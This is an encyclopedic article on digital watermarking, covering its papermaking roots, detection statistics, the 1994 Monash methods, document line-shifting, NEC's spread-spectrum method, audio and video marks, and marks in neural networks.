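# Digital watermarking, from hidden ownership marks in images, sound and video to marks in machine learning models

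## What a digital watermark is and how it is detected

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a digital object so that a detector with the right key can find it later. The object, called the host, may be a photograph, a song, a film, a computer program or, since 2017, a trained neural network. Owners hide marks to show who made a file or which customer leaked it, and AI companies now hide them to show that a machine generated an image. The technique's name comes from a 1994 paper. Researchers have argued almost from the start about whether a watermark can prove ownership. The argument changes for neural networks, because people value them for what they do and can copy them by imitating their answers.

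The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. The oldest watermarked paper in the archives dates from 1292 and comes from Fabriano, Italy, according to Hartung and Kutter's classic tutorial on digital watermarking, *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques* (1999). The tutorial also describes a French court case of 1887 in which the watermarks in two letters proved that someone had backdated them, a scandal that ended with President Grévy's resignation. Those watermarks came from a paper mill with no stake in the case, but a digital watermark usually comes from the same party who later cites it as evidence. The odds of a chance match, and who chose the key and when, therefore matter a great deal.

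Hartung and Kutter begin their case for watermarking with the failure of copy protection. A seller can lock a film, but paying customers must eventually receive a version they can watch, and they can copy it. A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it stays in the copy, and the owner can look for it later.

### Neighbouring techniques

Encryption is the lock in that story: it scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can open it, and its protection ends when a customer does. Metadata is information stored alongside the content, such as a photographer's name in an image file. Anyone can delete it, and websites often do so by accident. A cryptographic signature is a number computed from the exact bytes of a file and a private key. Changing one bit of the file invalidates it, so a signature catches tampering very well but cannot follow a picture through a resize. Most watermarks have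 the opposite purpose, to survive alteration. (Fragile watermarks, which break at the first change, also exist and serve to detect tampering.)

The standard behind *Content Credentials*, from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), specifies how a camera or an editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin. The signature ties the record to the exact file. Re-encoding, resizing, taking a screenshot or uploading to a social platform breaks that tie, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). The standard therefore allows a watermark or a fingerprint as a fallback for finding the record again.

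A fingerprint is an identifying feature that the object already has. To identify a picture, a program computes a short code from it and looks that up in a registry of known codes. The method doesn't alter the picture, so it works on old, unmarked archives, but any lookup may return the wrong item, and the risk grows with the size of the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service holding millions of items can tolerate at most one false match in ten million comparisons. Much of the older literature also uses "fingerprint" to mean a tracing mark, which is a separate watermark in each recipient's copy that makes it possible to trace a leaked copy to its source.

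Steganography, the technique closest to watermarking, hides a message so that nobody suspects it exists, and the message is usually lost if anyone alters the file. A watermark has to survive such changes even when everyone knows it is there. Google, for example, says publicly that it marks all its AI-generated imagery with a system called SynthID-Image. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues report in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that it has marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

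### Embedding, change and detection

A watermark passes through three stages. In the first, an embedder combines the host with a key and sometimes a message. A simple scheme for a greyscale photograph goes as follows. The key sets the starting point of a random-number generator, which produces a +1 or a −1 for every pixel. The embedder multiplies this pattern by a small strength *a* and adds it to the picture. If *x* is a pixel's brightness measured from the picture's average and *p* is its entry in the pattern, the marked pixel is

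*y* = *x* + *a·p*.

To find the mark, the detector regenerates the same pattern from the key, multiplies each pixel by its entry and averages the results over all *n* pixels. Because *p*² is always 1, the average comes to *a* plus the average of *x·p*. The picture is unrelated to the pattern, so that second term is close to zero, with a typical size of σ/√*n*, where σ is the spread of the brightness values. For a million pixels with a spread of 50 levels and a mark of one level on a scale of 0 to 255, the picture contributes noise of about 0.05 and the mark contributes 1, twenty times as much. No viewer would notice a change of one level, but it is easy to detect. With the wrong key, the average stays near zero.

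Recent systems replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks trained together, one to embed the watermark and one to extract it. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, notes that the extractor can then be regarded as the secret key.

The second stage is whatever happens to the file once it is in circulation. Many changes are innocent, such as compression, cropping or a photo filter, but some are deliberate attacks. In a removal attack, someone changes the file to destroy the mark. In an ambiguity attack, someone produces a second, equally convincing mark, so that nobody can tell whose is genuine. Innocent changes differ greatly in how much they damage the mark. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested openly available image watermarks, all those that met their basic standard survived compression, blurring and resizing. After a crop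 that kept only the middle quarter of the picture, two of the methods, TrustMark and Video Seal, did no better than chance, while a third, WAM, still recovered 96% of its bits.

The third stage is detection. A detector that has the unmarked original can subtract it to leave only the mark, and can detect and reverse a rotation of the image. But the owner must then store every original safely and know which one to fetch, which is unworkable for a service that scans the web for unknown files. Hartung and Kutter reported in 1999 that most of the recent methods did not need the original, an approach called blind detection.

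A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as a customer number, while a zero-bit watermark is simply present or absent. An owner can turn any message into a presence test by fixing the message in advance and checking for it, and can build a message out of many presence tests. The distinction still affects what survives changes such as compression. For one setting of an image watermark called PixelSeal, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that every compressed image passed a test for an expected 256-bit message, but only 32% returned all 256 bits correctly. That is good enough for a verifier who knows which message to expect, but not for someone who has to recover an unknown serial number.

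### What a mark has to do

Researchers have settled on roughly five requirements for a watermark. Fidelity means that the mark does little harm to the host, and robustness means that it survives changes to the host. Capacity is the number of bits the mark carries. Security means that the mark resists deliberate attempts to read, remove or forge it. Efficiency means that embedding and detecting the mark take little computation.

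The first three conflict with one another, as the simple scheme above shows. Suppose the owner wants to hide 100 bits. The embedder can give each bit its own 10,000 pixels, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. Noise from the picture then has a typical size of 50/√10,000 = 0.5 against a mark of 1, so about two bits in a hundred come out wrong even if no one has altered the file. With 1,000 bits, about a quarter come out wrong. Doubling the strength of the pattern nearly eliminates the errors at 100 bits but makes the mark easier to see. Error-correcting codes help, but they leave less room for the message. Of the 100 bits that TrustMark embeds, 61 carry the message, 35 repair errors and 4 record the version.

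Learned systems face the same trade-off between robustness and fidelity to the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran PixelSeal at several strengths on 85 images and compressed the results with JPEG. The whole 256-bit message survived in 2% of images at the weakest setting, 77% at twice that strength and 87% at four times that strength. Each increase in strength also made the marked images differ more from the originals. Another system, ChunkySeal, carries 1,024 bits, and its whole message survived in under 4% of images.

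Gowal and colleagues found that automatic measures of image quality could not replace people in judging fidelity. The developers of SynthID-Image therefore compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming for a watermark they could spot little better than chance. Drawings, logos and nearly uniform images were the most difficult because they have few places to hide a watermark. Leaving such images unmarked allows a better trade-off between fidelity and other requirements for the rest.

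Kerckhoffs's principle, which watermarking borrowed from cryptography, holds only partly for watermarks. It says that a method can be public as long as the key is secret. Hartung and Kutter warned that a mark becomes vulnerable if the public can use the detector, even without seeing how it works. An attacker can keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds the mark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources.

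Efficiency matters more for detectors than for embedders. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often, because platforms and search engines may eventually want to check most of what people share.

### Detection as a statistical test

A detector produces a score, and the owner sets a threshold above which a file counts as marked. The standard way to judge a score is to calculate its p-value, the probability that an unmarked file would score at least as high by chance. The false-positive rate is the proportion of unmarked files that exceed the threshold.

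Suppose the mark is a message of 32 bits. If an unmarked file yields bits that behave like fair coin flips, each has an even chance of agreeing with the owner's message, and all 32 agree with probability 1/2³², or about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a file that someone has compressed or cropped seldom returns every bit, so the owner will want to accept fewer. The chance that at least *k* of *n* bits agree is

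P = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k*+1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *i*) counts the ways of choosing *i* bits out of *n*. For 32 bits the odds worsen quickly:

| Bits that must match | Chance that an unmarked file passes |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 8.1 million |
| 28 | 1 in 104,000 |
| 23 | 1 in 100 |

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) uses the threshold in the last row. That threshold is reasonable for a laboratory comparison but would be useless on a large platform. Fernandez points out that even a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false detections a day at the scale of Facebook.

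The risk of a false match also rises with the number of keys tried. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which describes a way to give each user of an image generator a separate mark, gives the formula. With *N* keys and a false-positive rate *p* for each, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly *N* times *p* while that product is small. With a million customers, an unmarked file has about one chance in 4,300 of matching somebody if all 32 bits must agree. If 28 are enough, it will wrongly match about ten people on average.

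A worse problem for ownership claims is that all of these figures assume the owner fixed the key and the message before looking at the file. Someone who chooses the message afterwards can run the extractor on any picture, write down the 32 bits that come out and claim that these were their mark all along. A small p-value is therefore weak evidence of ownership unless there is an independent record of when the claimant chose the key and message.

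The coin-flip assumption can also fail. Gowal and colleagues report that the bits from a learned extractor usually do not behave like fair coins, so they run the detector on a large set of unmarked images and count how many score at least as high as the suspect image. If *m* of *n* do, the p-value is (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1). This method avoids the assumption, but a p-value of one in a million requires about a million unmarked images.

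A detector's yes-or-no verdict can be much less reliable than the theory suggests. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the built-in detectors of the TrustMark family reported a watermark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They advise checking for the expected message instead of trusting the verdict. They also warn that a small test can establish little. Showing by observation alone that a false-positive rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,688 independent unmarked files without a single false alarm.

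### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which in current language models run to billions or more. Training sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values, then repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Training is expensive, so owners want to protect the result. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that a network often has far more weights than its task needs, so many different settings work about equally well, and an owner can pick one that also encodes a mark. The owner normally does this during training, since it is hard to predict how changing finished weights would affect performance. As a result, there is often no unmarked original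 to compare with. Fidelity also has a different meaning for networks, because, as *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out, only how well the network does its job matters, not the weights themselves.

A useful watermark in a neural network has to survive fine-tuning and pruning, much as a mark in a photograph has to survive JPEG compression. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data to adapt the network to another task, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero so that the network can run on a weaker device. Users may do either without trying to remove the mark.

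In distillation, which has no close counterpart in media, someone sends a network many inputs, collects its answers, and trains a second network to give the same ones. Doing this without permission is called model extraction. The second network has its own weights, and whoever trains it never needs to see the first network's weights. There is therefore no reason to expect a mark that exists only in the first network's weights to appear in the copy. Li and colleagues describe the ideal as a mark that the copy inherits through the answers, which would require the mark to show in the network's behavior.

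## 1990 to 1999: the first hidden marks and the growth of a research field

Histories of digital watermarking usually start in November 1994, when van Schyndel, Tirkel and Osborne (1994), from the physics department of Monash University in Australia, presented *A digital watermark* at an image-processing conference in Austin, Texas, although by then people had been hiding identification marks in recordings for forty years and the term "digital watermark" had been in print for about six. The paper showed image-processing specialists two simple methods for marking ordinary digital pictures, one year after the first popular web browser gave publishers a reason to care about such marks. That timing probably accounts for much of the paper's reputation.

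### Forerunners

Papermakers made the original watermarks by fixing a pattern of thin wire to the mould, which left the paper thinner and more transparent along the wire. By the eighteenth century banks relied on these marks to prevent forgery, and forgers had begun to copy them. The standard textbook, *Digital Watermarking and Steganography* by Cox, Miller, Bloom and colleagues (2008), describes the case of John Mathison, who worked out how to counterfeit the watermark in bank paper. In 1779 he offered to reveal his method, and a way to detect it, in exchange for a pardon. The bank declined, and he was hanged.

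*The First 50 Years of Electronic Watermarking* (Cox and Miller, 2002) traces electronic watermarking back to 1954, when Emil Hembrooke of the Muzak Corporation, which supplied background music to businesses, filed a patent for marking recordings. His device switched on and off a filter that removed a narrow band of sound around 1 kHz. The length of each gap stood for a dot or a dash, spelling an identification code in Morse. In the patent, which was issued in 1961, Hembrooke compares the result to "a watermark in paper" and gives the prevention of piracy as its purpose. Muzak used the system until about 1984. Cox and Miller wonder whether it started the persistent rumour that Muzak was sending its listeners subliminal advertisements.

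Hembrooke's scheme had a host, a message and a detector but no key, so anyone who knew about the 1 kHz band could read the code, or erase it by filtering out that band throughout. Crosby (1974), in the patent *Communication Including Submerged Identification Signal*, removed a similar narrow frequency band from a broadcast programme and placed a coded tone in it. A later patent, *Signal identification*, treats Crosby's method as conventional and proposes labelling recordings with their origin, their copyright owner and the royalties due.

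In 1979 Szepanski described a machine-readable pattern to protect documents against counterfeiting. At a military communications conference in 1990, Tanaka, Nakamura and Matsui presented a method for hiding secret information in a dithered image, which imitates shades of grey with patterns of dots.

Tirkel and Osborne usually get the credit for coining "digital watermark" in December 1992, and Hartung and Kutter also credit Tirkel's group. But according to *Digital Watermarking and Steganography*, Komatsu and Tominaga appear to have used the term in 1988. It was in print in English by May 1990, in *A proposal on digital watermark in document image communication*, which defines a digital watermark as a coding scheme that embeds secret information in a document image, much as a watermark sits in paper. The proposal relied on predictive coding, a compression method that predicts each part of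 an image from earlier parts and stores only the error. It also included a criterion for security and simulations of a few illegal actions against the mark.

So the Australians were not the first to use the name, but they may well have reached it independently, since their early papers spell it as two words, "water mark", and Hartung and Kutter describe the idea of marking digital images as arising separately in 1990 and around 1993. In March 1993 Ringuette (1993) raised a similar idea in a message headed *Tagging data to detect thieves*, posted to the cypherpunks, a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. A question in another forum about "permanent signatures for pictures" had prompted the message.

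### The two methods of 1994

Tirkel, Osborne and four colleagues published "Electronic Water Mark" in 1993, at a conference at Macquarie University in Sydney. According to Anderson and Petitcolas's annotated bibliography *Information Hiding* (1999), the paper suggested marking still images with spread spectrum, a radio technique that spreads a weak signal widely to make it hard for an enemy to find or jam. The 1994 paper developed this idea for a standard test format, an image of 512 by 512 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255.

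A computer stores each brightness as eight binary digits. The last, called the least significant bit, changes the brightness by only one level and is 1 for odd values and 0 for even ones. Both methods use this small range, and both start from an m-sequence, a string of bits that looks random although a simple rule generates it. For example, a short m-sequence can start with 1 1 1, with each new bit being 1 if exactly one of the bits one place and three places back is 1. This gives 1 1 1 0 1 0 0, which then repeats. When this sequence is compared with a copy of itself rotated by one to six places, the two agree in three positions and disagree in four. All seven positions agree only when the two line up exactly. A detector can therefore find where the sequence begins by trying every alignment and looking for the one with the most matches.

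In the first method, the embedder replaces the last bit of each pixel with a bit of the sequence. The table shows this for eight pixels, using the seven-bit sequence above plus an extra 0 to make the number of ones and zeros equal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | 120 | 123 | 121 | 122 | 118 | 121 | 120 | 119 |
| Secret bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
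| First method: last bit replaced | 121 | 123 | 121 | 122 | 119 | 120 | 120 | 118 |
| The same after coin flips | 121 | 122 | 121 | 123 | 118 | 120 | 121 | 118 |
| Second method: 1 added or subtracted | 121 | 124 | 122 | 121 | 119 | 120 | 119 | 118 |
| The same after coin flips | 121 | 124 | 123 | 121 | 118 | 120 | 119 | 118 |

The embedder makes a pixel odd to write a 1 and even to write a 0. Four of the eight pixels change, each by one level. The detector only has to check which pixels are odd, and van Schyndel and colleagues list this "easy and rapid decoding" as the method's advantage. A picture of this size can also hold 262,144 bits.

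Suppose a pirate replaces the last bit of every pixel with a random one. In the table, the random bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0. Four of the eight match the secret bits, as one would expect of a picture that was never marked. The pirate needs no key and alters the picture no more than the owner did. Error-correcting codes cannot recover the message, because the random bits hold no trace of it. Ordinary JPEG compression does similar damage, since it often shifts pixels by a level or more. The paper describes both methods as "potentially compatible" with JPEG, which seems optimistic for this one.

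Five years later, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in the survey *Information Hiding*, complained that many programs for hiding messages still used the last bits, which a capable opponent could find and remove trivially. They also pointed out that an owner who relies on a mark in court will have to disclose how it works. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore matters even more for marks that serve as evidence, and a last-bit mark would be useless after its first trial. But because last-bit marks are so easy to destroy, they can help detect tampering. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a method from a 1995 article by Walton that computes a checksum from the seven higher bits of the pixels and hides it in randomly chosen last bits. If someone edits the picture, the checksum no longer matches.

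The second method adds the sequence to the picture instead of overwriting pixel values, much like the simple scheme in the previous section. In the table, a secret 1 raises the pixel by one level and a secret 0 lowers it by one. The detector's score is the sum of the pixels in the first group minus the sum of those in the second, divided by eight. This gives (482 − 482)/8 = 0 for the original pixels and (486 − 478)/8 = 1 for the marked ones.

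If the pirate now applies the same coin flips, two pixels change and the score is still 1. The score is exactly the same by chance, but the mark survives because the last bit alone doesn't show whether the embedder added or subtracted 1. Either change flips that bit. The information is in the higher digits, which the pirate has not touched. On average, scrambling the last bits leaves the score unchanged and adds a little noise.

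Eight pixels of a real photograph would rarely cancel to zero as these do, so the detector needs many more. By the formula from the previous section, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with a brightness spread of 50 levels contributes noise of about 50/512, or 0.1, against a mark of 1. According to the abstract, the mark can also survive some processing, such as averaging, because the method is linear. If someone averages a marked picture with an unmarked copy, the detector's score falls by half but remains easy to see.

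This method stores less information, since the whole pattern carries only one bit or a few. It also needs the picture and the pattern to line up, so a slight rotation or change of size can keep the detector from finding the mark. Many of the stronger methods that followed also added a pattern and detected it by correlation, but they placed it in the picture's frequency components instead of its pixels.

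### Marking documents by moving lines and words

A group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey was working on text at the same time. In *Electronic Marking and Identification Techniques to Discourage Document Copying*, Brassil, Low and colleagues (1994) proposed putting a tracing mark in each subscriber's copy of an electronic publication. According to a rumour repeated in *Digital Watermarking and Steganography*, Margaret Thatcher had already used this idea in 1981 to find out which minister was leaking cabinet papers, by giving each one a copy with its own word spacing.

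The Bell Labs patent, *Document copying deterrent method*, describes how to make copies differ by shifting whole lines up or down, shifting words sideways, or altering features of the printed characters. A codebook records which code went to which subscriber. Readers don't notice a line shift of 1/300 of an inch, less than a tenth of a millimetre, but it survives photocopying. If every second line stays fixed, the detector can compare the gaps above and below each movable line, and this comparison still works if a copier moves the whole page. On a page of 41 lines, 20 can move up or down, which gives more than a million codes.

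A follow-up paper, *Document Identification To Discourage Illicit Copying*, describes two detectors for reading the shifts from a noisy copy. One finds the centre of the ink in each line or word and measures the distances between centres. The other correlates the scanned text with the patterns that the possible shifts would produce. The paper derives the best possible version of each detector and its probability of error. It also recommends shifting a line vertically and its words horizontally, in case the copy is distorted more in one direction than the other.

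Anyone can remove the mark completely by retyping the text, or by extracting it and setting it again with even spacing. The scheme also can't mark a plain text file, which has no layout to shift. It could still deter copying, because resetting a long document takes work and many people would rather buy a copy.

### From scattered papers to a field

Each time a song was copied on analog tape it sounded worse, which limited piracy. Digital recorders removed that limit, and the web removed the cost of distribution. The Mosaic browser appeared in November 1993, and people soon wanted to download pictures, music and films. Petitcolas and colleagues write that the main force behind the research was fear of perfect copies in the music, film, book and software industries. For films, the consortium behind the DVD called for proposals for a mark that players and recorders would obey. Commercial films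 would be marked "never copy" and television broadcasts "copy once only", while home videos would have no mark.

Researchers met this demand with a burst of overlapping inventions, many of them listed in Anderson and Petitcolas's bibliography. In 1995 Caronni proposed giving each customer's copy of an image a different pattern of slightly lighter and darker rectangles. A 1996 method called Patchwork used a secret random choice to pick thousands of pairs of pixels and increased the difference in brightness within each pair. In the same year Pitas increased the contrast between two randomly chosen sets of pixels. Both 1996 methods are closely related to the second method of 1994, because raising one secret set of pixels relative to another amounts to adding a pattern of pluses and minuses. In a 2002 review of the book *Digital Watermarking*, Honsinger was still complaining about "rampant re-invention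 of basic algorithms". Because researchers so often arrived at the same scheme, arguments over who was first probably matter less here than in most fields.

The first academic conference on information hiding met in May 1996 at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, England, as part of a six-month research programme on computer security, cryptography and coding theory. It brought watermarking together with older subjects such as steganography and covert channels, and the participants agreed on a common vocabulary. They called the hidden message "embedded data", the image or sound that carries it a "cover-image" or "cover-audio", the result a "stego-object" and the secret key a "stego-key". Copyright marks were either watermarks, which name the owner, or "fingerprints", the older term for tracing marks. Petitcolas and colleagues wrote that fingerprints could help "to identify copyright violators"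 and watermarks "to prosecute them". Using watermarks for prosecution presumes that a hidden mark would count as proof of ownership, which other researchers were already starting to dispute.

The agreed vocabulary only partly stuck. Few people outside steganography now say "stego-object", and Honsinger found technical terms with several meanings in 2002. Growth was easier to see. Petitcolas and colleagues printed the number of publications on digital watermarking in INSPEC, a database of abstracts in physics, engineering and computing:

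| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 2 |
| 1993 | 2 |
| 1994 | 4 |
| 1995 | 13 |
| 1996 | 29 |
| 1997 | 64 |
| 1998 | 103 |

The count dates from January 1999, so the last figure is probably too low. Publication took off in 1995, when the number more than tripled. This agrees with Hartung and Kutter, who date serious attention to 1995 and 1996. The four publications of 1994 look like the end of the quiet period. In January 1999 the optical engineering society SPIE held a conference in San Jose on the security and watermarking of multimedia, and its proceedings alone contained about forty papers.

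Companies and public projects began developing watermarking systems before researchers had settled much. The Fraunhofer Institute in Darmstadt developed a system called SysCoP, and the European Union funded two projects, VIVA and Talisman, to test marks that would let a computer recognise programmes as they were broadcast. Verance sold audio watermarking to the music business. Digimarc, the best-known firm for pictures, holds the patent *Graphics processing system employing embedded code signals* by Geoffrey Rhoads. It bundled its embedder and detector with Adobe's Photoshop, the leading image editor. Photographers could now mark their pictures without technical knowledge of watermarking, but anyone with Photoshop also had a detector to test attacks against, a weakness that Hartung and Kutter warned about.

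## 1995 to 2001: methods for marks that survive copying and compression

JPEG and similar compression methods save space by discarding detail that people barely notice, and many early digital marks were hidden in that detail. In a 1995 report for the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, Cox, Kilian, Leighton and Shamoon argued that a mark belongs in the parts of a picture or recording that matter most to viewers and listeners, because damaging those parts enough to destroy the mark would also ruin the work.

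But people also notice changes there most easily, so the four researchers used spread spectrum, as Tirkel's group had suggested in 1993. They divided the mark among many components and changed each one only slightly. A detector that knows the pattern can add up the small changes. When NEC announced the method, Reuters pointed out that IBM and Digimarc had similar technology, according to Tech Monitor. Hartung and Kutter credit Boland and colleagues with independently developing a related method.

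### The thousand largest coefficients

The method works on frequencies instead of pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses, expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each pattern has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength. A 256-by-256-pixel picture has 65,536 coefficients, and the largest usually belong to the broad patterns. JPEG discards mostly fine patterns.

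In the NEC experiments, the embedder took the 1,000 largest coefficients, leaving out the one for average brightness. The mark was a list of 1,000 random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *v* is a coefficient and *w* is the corresponding number in the mark, the new coefficient is

*v*′ = *v*(1 + 0.1*w*).

A coefficient of 2,000 with a *w* of 0.5 becomes 2,100. The typical change is about a tenth of the coefficient, so large coefficients change more than small ones. This relies on the rough assumption that a strong pattern hides a larger change from the eye than a weak one does. The embedder then reverses the transform to get an ordinary picture.

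NEC's patent on the method, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, based on an application filed in September 1995, also covers a way of measuring how much change each coefficient can take. The owner damages a copy of the picture, for example by compressing it, and measures how much each coefficient changes. Those that change a lot can carry a stronger mark. The inventors drew the mark's values from a bell curve instead of using only pluses and minuses because they thought a group of customers could defeat a two-valued mark more easily by combining their copies.

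### What the score means

To check a suspect picture, the owner compares its coefficients with those of the unmarked original. Suppose compression has changed the 2,100 in the example to 2,084. The owner divides by the original 2,000, subtracts 1 and divides by 0.1, which gives 0.42 instead of the 0.5 that went in. Doing this for all 1,000 coefficients gives an extracted list *w**, and the detector compares it with the true list *w*:

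score = (*w*₁**w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ**w*ₙ) / √(*w*₁*² + … + *w*ₙ*²).

If the suspect picture does not carry the mark, the extracted list is independent of *w*. Each product in the top line is then a fixed number from the list times a random number from *w*, so it has mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the size of the fixed number. The bottom line is the standard deviation of the whole sum, so the score of an unmarked picture has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever its content and however anyone has processed it. This still holds if the owner cleans up the extracted list before scoring it, as long as the cleaning does not depend on the mark.

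In a perfect copy, the extracted list is identical to the mark. The numerator of the score is then the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, or about 1,000, and the denominator is the square root of that sum. The score is therefore about √1,000, or 31.6.

At a threshold of 6, an unmarked picture would pass about once in a billion tries. The patent gives 5 as a score that chance is very unlikely to exceed (the odds are about one in 3.5 million), and recommends a somewhat higher threshold when there are many marks on file. With a million marks on file, an unmarked picture has about one chance in four of matching one of them at a threshold of 5, and about one in a thousand at 6.

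The formula also shows how much damage the mark can survive. If an attacker who doesn't know the mark adds random noise *s* times as strong as the mark to every marked coefficient, the expected score is about 31.6/√(1 + *s*²), which falls to 6 when *s* is a little over 5. Since the mark changes each coefficient by about 10%, the attacker would have to change the 1,000 most important coefficients by about 50% each, which would ruin the picture.

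### The tests

The NEC group tested the method by checking a marked image against 100 lists, the true mark and random ones, and only the true mark stood out in the detector's response. The true mark's score stayed well above chance after they compressed the image with JPEG at 10% quality, which damaged it visibly, and at 5% quality. The score also stayed well above chance after they shrank the image to half its width and height and enlarged it again, which discarded three quarters of the data.

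For the cropping test, the researchers kept only the central quarter of the picture and filled in the rest from the unmarked original, and the detector still found the mark. The hardest test seems to have been printing the picture, photocopying the print and scanning the photocopy. The detector's response rose well above chance when the researchers subtracted the average from the extracted list of numbers and kept only the sign of each result. Keeping only the signs stops a few badly distorted coefficients from dominating the total.

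They also put five marks into the picture one after another, and separately averaged five copies that each carried a different mark. In both tests they tried 1,000 lists, and the five genuine ones stood out as spikes. This agrees with the formula, which gives five equally strong marks a score of about √(1,000/5), or 14, each because each acts as noise for the others. By the same reasoning, about 28 customers would have to average their copies to bring every score below 6. The averaging test covers only small groups that use the simplest method, and other researchers designed codes specifically to catch colluding recipients.

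The results depended a good deal on having the original picture, which the owner used to extract the mark and fill in the cropped area. To undo a rotation or a stretch, the owner would have to match at least four points by hand between the original and the suspect copy. Detectors that worked without the original had far more trouble with geometric changes, even very small ones.

### Koch and Zhao's blocks

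Koch and Zhao published a different way of marking DCT coefficients at about the same time. Their method divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and uses the key to choose some of the blocks. In each chosen block, it picks a pair of medium-frequency coefficients from a list of 12 pairs. The embedder makes the first coefficient larger than the second to write a 1, and smaller to write a 0.

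For example, the embedder might write a 1 by setting the two coefficients to 44 and 34. JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step, and stronger compression uses larger steps. With a step of 16 the coefficients become 48 and 32, so the bit survives, but with a step of 40 both become 40 and the bit is lost. Koch and Zhao took JPEG's steps into account when choosing how far to separate the pair, and their marks survived compression down to about 50% quality.

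NEC's patent contrasts this figure with its own 5% and attributes the difference to Koch and Zhao choosing frequencies without considering which ones matter most to a viewer. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two methods do different jobs. Koch and Zhao's detector can read a message from the marked picture alone, because it only compares two numbers within the picture. NEC's detector needs the original and a list of candidate marks. A company searching the web for stolen pictures would have found Koch and Zhao's method easier to use.

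### Hiding marks below the threshold of sight and hearing

Changing coefficients by a fixed percentage only roughly matches what people notice. Later methods used models of perceptual masking, in which a strong pattern or sound hides a weaker one near it. Hartung and Kutter describe an image method in which Tao and Dickinson sorted blocks into six classes by how easily a viewer would notice noise in them. Edges were the most sensitive, followed by uniform areas, and very busy textures were the least sensitive. Podilchuk's method uses a model of eyesight to estimate the smallest visible change to each coefficient and limits the mark accordingly. Kutter and colleagues instead put the mark only in the blue channel of a colour picture, where they could make it stronger with little visible effect.

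Marks are harder to hide in sound than in images or video. Hearing is more sensitive than sight, and a second of CD-quality sound has only 44,100 samples per channel, while a second of European television has more than ten million pixels. Boney, Tewfik and Hamdy, in *Digital Watermarks for Audio Signals* (1996), started with a pseudorandom sequence like the ones van Schyndel's group had used and shaped it so that the music would mask it.

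They cut the recording into short overlapping blocks. For each block, they used the hearing model from the MPEG audio standard to work out how loud a noise could be at each frequency while still being covered by the music. They then filtered the mark's sequence to keep its spectrum below that limit. This did not fully hide the mark around sudden sounds. If a block contains silence followed by the click of a castanet, the model allows a loud mark, but the filter spreads the mark over the whole block and the listener hears it just before the click. They therefore also made the mark rise and fall with the energy of the music.

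Compression at low bit rates keeps mostly low frequencies, so enough of the mark has to be in that range. One method compressed a marked and an unmarked version at a low bit rate and took the difference, which is the part of the mark that survives compression. A second mark in the remaining detail helped detection at higher bit rates.

Eight people listened to four pieces, including a Schubert sonata, a castanet recording and Suzanne Vega's unaccompanied song "Tom's Diner", which has silences where a mark would stand out. None of the listeners heard a difference. But the test was informal and the researchers were among the listeners, so it is weaker evidence than the detection results.

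Boney and colleagues tested their audio watermark by adding as much noise as the music would cover, as a pirate might, and then compressing the recordings with MPEG Layer III, now better known as MP3. They detected the mark in all or nearly all trials at each of several bit rates, with hardly any false alarms. They got similar results after a cruder form of compression that audibly damaged the music. As in the NEC method, the detector needed the original, which it compressed at the same rate and subtracted. The paper concludes that the mark also survives changes of speed, although an earlier passage describes the tests of such changes as still in progress.

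Boney and colleagues criticised the NEC method for marking only the largest components and ignoring how people see. They wanted to use the whole spectrum, because a mark with more energy is easier to detect, and masking allows a mark to have more energy without becoming audible.

### Video

Video has plenty of pixels to hide a mark in, but so much data makes complicated methods too slow. Services also store films in compressed form, and decompressing and recompressing a film to mark each customer's copy would be impractical. Pirates can also attack the mark by dropping, swapping or averaging a few frames, which a casual viewer may not notice at 25 or 30 frames a second.

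Hartung and Girod avoided full decompression by adding the DCT coefficients of a spread-spectrum pattern directly to those in the compressed video. Their embedder could skip any change that would make a coefficient take up more space, so the file did not grow. The pattern repeated each bit over so many pixels that the bit could still be read despite the skipped changes. Compressed video stores many frames as differences from other frames, so a mark in one frame would carry over into the next. The embedder added a correction to cancel this effect.

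To resist attacks such as frame averaging, Swanson and colleagues split each scene into parts that stay steady and parts that change, and marked both. Averaging frames hardly affects the steady part, and a detector can find the mark in one frame without knowing its position in the film. The method takes a lot of computation. Kalker and colleagues prioritized speed in JAWS ("just another watermarking system"), which monitors television broadcasts. It repeats a pattern of 128 by 128 pixels over the whole frame, so if the picture has shifted, the detector only has to try 16,384 positions instead of one for every pixel in the frame.

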